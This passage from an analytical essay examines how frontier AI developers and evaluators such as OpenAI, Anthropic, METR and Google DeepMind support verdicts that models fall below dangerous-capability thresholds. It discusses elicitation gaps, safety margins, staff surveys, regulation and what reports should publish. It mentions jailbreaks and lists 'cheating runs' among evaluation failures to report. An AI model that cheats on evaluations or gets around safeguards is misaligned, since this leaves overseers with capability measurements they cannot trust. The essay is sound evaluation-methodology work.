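Some developers support a verdict by showing that a model is no more capable than one they have already judged acceptable. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights, so OpenAI tried to close the elicitation gap itself by training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The fine-tuned version did worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. METR contributed to the wider risk assessment, according to its *November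 2025 progress report* (2025).

Testing the fine-tuned model gives stronger evidence than testing the original would have, because the measured score already includes much of what an attacker could add by fine-tuning. The remaining gap is between OpenAI's fine-tuning and the best an attacker could do. The tipping point is at least the distance from the fine-tuned model's score to o3's, since the High threshold lies above o3. Its actual value depends on how far above o3 the threshold lies, which a comparison with o3 cannot show.

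Anthropic's recent verdicts also rely on comparisons with other models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, compares the model with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 can help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but does not reach the threshold for novel ones (CB-2). It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

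Readers could calculate a tipping point for this verdict by counting weaknesses instead of tasks, if they knew how many there were and how many would have to disappear for the model to reach CB-2. If any one weakness is enough to keep the model below CB-2, the verdict fails only if poor elicitation caused all of them. Several weaknesses may share a cause, which would make that condition easier to meet. Finding the same weaknesses in the next model is not independent confirmation if Anthropic tested both models in the same way.

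Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also miss a large cumulative gain. If the tests are too imprecise to detect a 15% improvement, five such improvements in a row would double the capability, even though each model seemed about as capable as the last. Developers can prevent this by periodically comparing the current model with the threshold itself or with a much older model.

For AI research, the Opus 5.5 card gives something closer to a numerical threshold. Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of development, and that the model remains far from substituting for its research staff. This summary omits the acceleration that Anthropic did measure. To reach the threshold, better use of the model would have to multiply that acceleration by about 1.5 if it was 1.3×, but only by about 1.1 if it was 1.8×.

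Elicitation here includes how Anthropic's own staff work. They may need months to build tools around a new model and learn which tasks to give it, so the acceleration in the first weeks could be well below what they eventually reach. Requiring a sustained acceleration avoids false alarms from a brief spurt, but a real increase would also not count until it had lasted for some time.

Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR says it did not intend to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's testing is outside evidence about the model's ability, but it does not give the margin missing from Anthropic's summary.

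### Staff surveys

When a model scores close to the maximum on a test, the test can no longer support a claim that the model is below a threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to claim that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, had also included a staff survey, listed alongside software and AI research tasks.

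A survey can address the elicitation gap more directly than a test can. Evaluators can ask staff what the model would do with a better scaffold or a few more months of work on tools, and the answer is in effect an estimate of the reachable score. The company's own researchers are well placed to answer because they use the model every day and know what the job requires.

Sixteen answers are not much evidence. Even if all 16 employees thought the model could not do the job, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree (one-sided 95% upper limit). That calculation assumes the respondents are a random sample and answer independently, but colleagues who use the same tools may all be unaware of the same technique. The respondents also work for a company with an interest in the result.

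The survey has a tipping point if the company states in advance how many positive answers would change its verdict. A majority rule would require nine of the 16 to say that the model could do the job. If the purpose is to find out whether anyone can get the model to do it, one well-supported positive answer might be enough, because an attacker or a future research team needs only one method that works. Averaging the answers would then obscure the most important one. Evaluators could ask each employee who answers positively to demonstrate the method on a real piece of work, which would replace an opinion with a measured score.

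### A trial with no significant effect

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested in a randomised trial whether AI models help novices with biology laboratory tasks. They found no significant improvement in their main outcome. When they pooled the data across tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The paper did not set a capability threshold, so suppose that a policy required stronger safeguards if a model at least doubled novices' chance of success. The estimated uplift is below 2, but would reach 2 if better elicitation multiplied it by 1.43. However, the interval already includes 2, so if the verdict requires the whole interval to lie below the threshold, it fails even if the elicitation was perfect.

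If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true uplift is at least 2. That chance rises to 29% if more skilled prompting would have raised the uplift by a factor of 1.2, and to 50% if the factor is about 1.4.

A larger trial would help, but the required size grows quickly with the elicitation gap. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, the trial would need about three times the original number of participants for the top of the interval to fall to 2. It would need about 13 times the original number to also allow for an elicitation gap of 1.2. Evaluators could avoid much of that increase by training participants to use the model well, which would narrow the gap.

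The same data can support a below-threshold verdict at a higher threshold. If the policy set the threshold at a fivefold uplift, the tipping point would be a factor of 3.6 for the estimate and 1.9 for the top of the interval. Readers could ask whether a skilled user or a newer model would nearly double the uplift. A newer model that did so would not make the verdict on the original model wrong, but it would limit how long that verdict was useful.

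### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Google DeepMind's safety buffers are alert thresholds, set below the capability threshold and meant to warn that a model may reach it before the next round of tests. In the invented example, where the capability threshold is 50%, the evaluators might set an alert threshold at 35%. A model that scored just below 35% would reach the capability threshold if its elicitation gap was 15 percentage points, or if 23% of its failures were false.

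That margin would have covered the 8 points that METR's work on scaffolds added to GPT-4's score, but not the 25 points that models gained on Humanity's Last Exam from repeated answers with feedback. The margin also has to cover progress between tests. If new techniques add 10 points in that time, only 5 are left for what the evaluators originally missed. METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the advantage that readers can see how much of the margin remains after progress and statistical uncertainty.

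A margin for one kind of error may not help with another. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The wider margin makes its classifiers block more requests, but it does not make the company's measurement of the underlying capability more cautious.

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the risk assessment, and the Code's examples include under-elicitation of model capabilities and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The second example would cover how much re-tests have raised earlier scores. The margin should also allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that fail.

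The Code does not set the size of this margin or prescribe how to calculate it. If developers reported a tipping point, regulators could check the chosen margin against the gains seen when similar models were re-tested.

Developers' own policies rarely give regulators enough information to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. One framework earned 75% for its standard of elicitation, but overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%.

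Part of the problem is that the companies do not define their thresholds precisely. All 12 received grades below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. No one can calculate the distance from a model's score to such a threshold. The grades measure what companies commit to on paper, so a low grade does not show that a company elicits its models badly.

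Written commitments may nonetheless have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. What counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to report the threshold, the score and the tipping point would be easier to enforce than a promise to elicit capabilities adequately, because anyone can check whether the numbers were reported.

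### What a report has to publish

Academic papers often omit even basic details of elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Of the papers whose full text they examined, only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

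Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the papers' findings were wrong, and did not repeat the evaluations with better models or settings. But they illustrate how small shortfalls could together hide most of what a model can do, even if the evaluator makes no serious mistake. If nine aspects of an evaluation, such as the prompt, the tools and the token budget, each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, the evaluation recovers only 39% of it. That is just below the 40% recovery share at which the verdict in the invented example fails. At 95% each, the evaluation recovers 63% and the verdict holds. They caution that real effects are not independent, since one technique can compensate for the lack of another.

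They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which system was tested and how. Such checklists would help readers judge whether a tipping point is plausible, but readers also need the underlying results. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct a published claim from each of 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI tests, and succeeded for only 14. For many of the others, the test code was available but the original observations or scoring decisions were not. Rerunning the test would not fill this gap, because it would produce new results instead of showing how the evaluators reached the old ones.

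The table lists what readers need to calculate a tipping point and to judge whether an elicitation gap of that size is likely.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The threshold as a number on the test's own scale, and whether the estimate or its confidence limit must stay below it | Calculate the tipping point for the score and for the test |
| The numbers of successes, tasks and attempts per task | Allow for sampling error and for repeated attempts at the same task |
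| The number of refusals, crashes, exhausted budgets, cheating runs and wrong answers, with any shared causes | Vary the assumption about each kind of failure |
| The actor and the period that the verdict covers | Decide which reachable score is relevant, and how much of the margin future progress will use up |
| The prompts, tools, scaffold, token budget and fine-tuning | Identify techniques that the evaluators did not try |
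| The gain from each technique they did try, including those that failed | Compare the tipping point with measured effects on the same model |
| The share of a known hidden capability that the same procedure recovers | Check whether the procedure is sensitive enough for the verdict |

The first two rows are enough for the calculation and would add only a few lines to a report. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives at least part of the information listed in nearly every row, but no exact threshold. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol also lacks an exact threshold. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives a numerical threshold for AI research but no measured acceleration to compare with it.

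Developers may have good reasons to withhold some of this. A detailed account of which prompts and tools made a model better at designing weapons could help someone who wanted to do the same. Developers may also keep details secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI gave METR confidential information that, according to METR, supports the 20-hour limit on its projection, and readers cannot check it. But developers could still publish the threshold, the score and the gain from each technique as numbers, without describing the techniques. An outside evaluator with access to the confidential details could then confirm the numbers.
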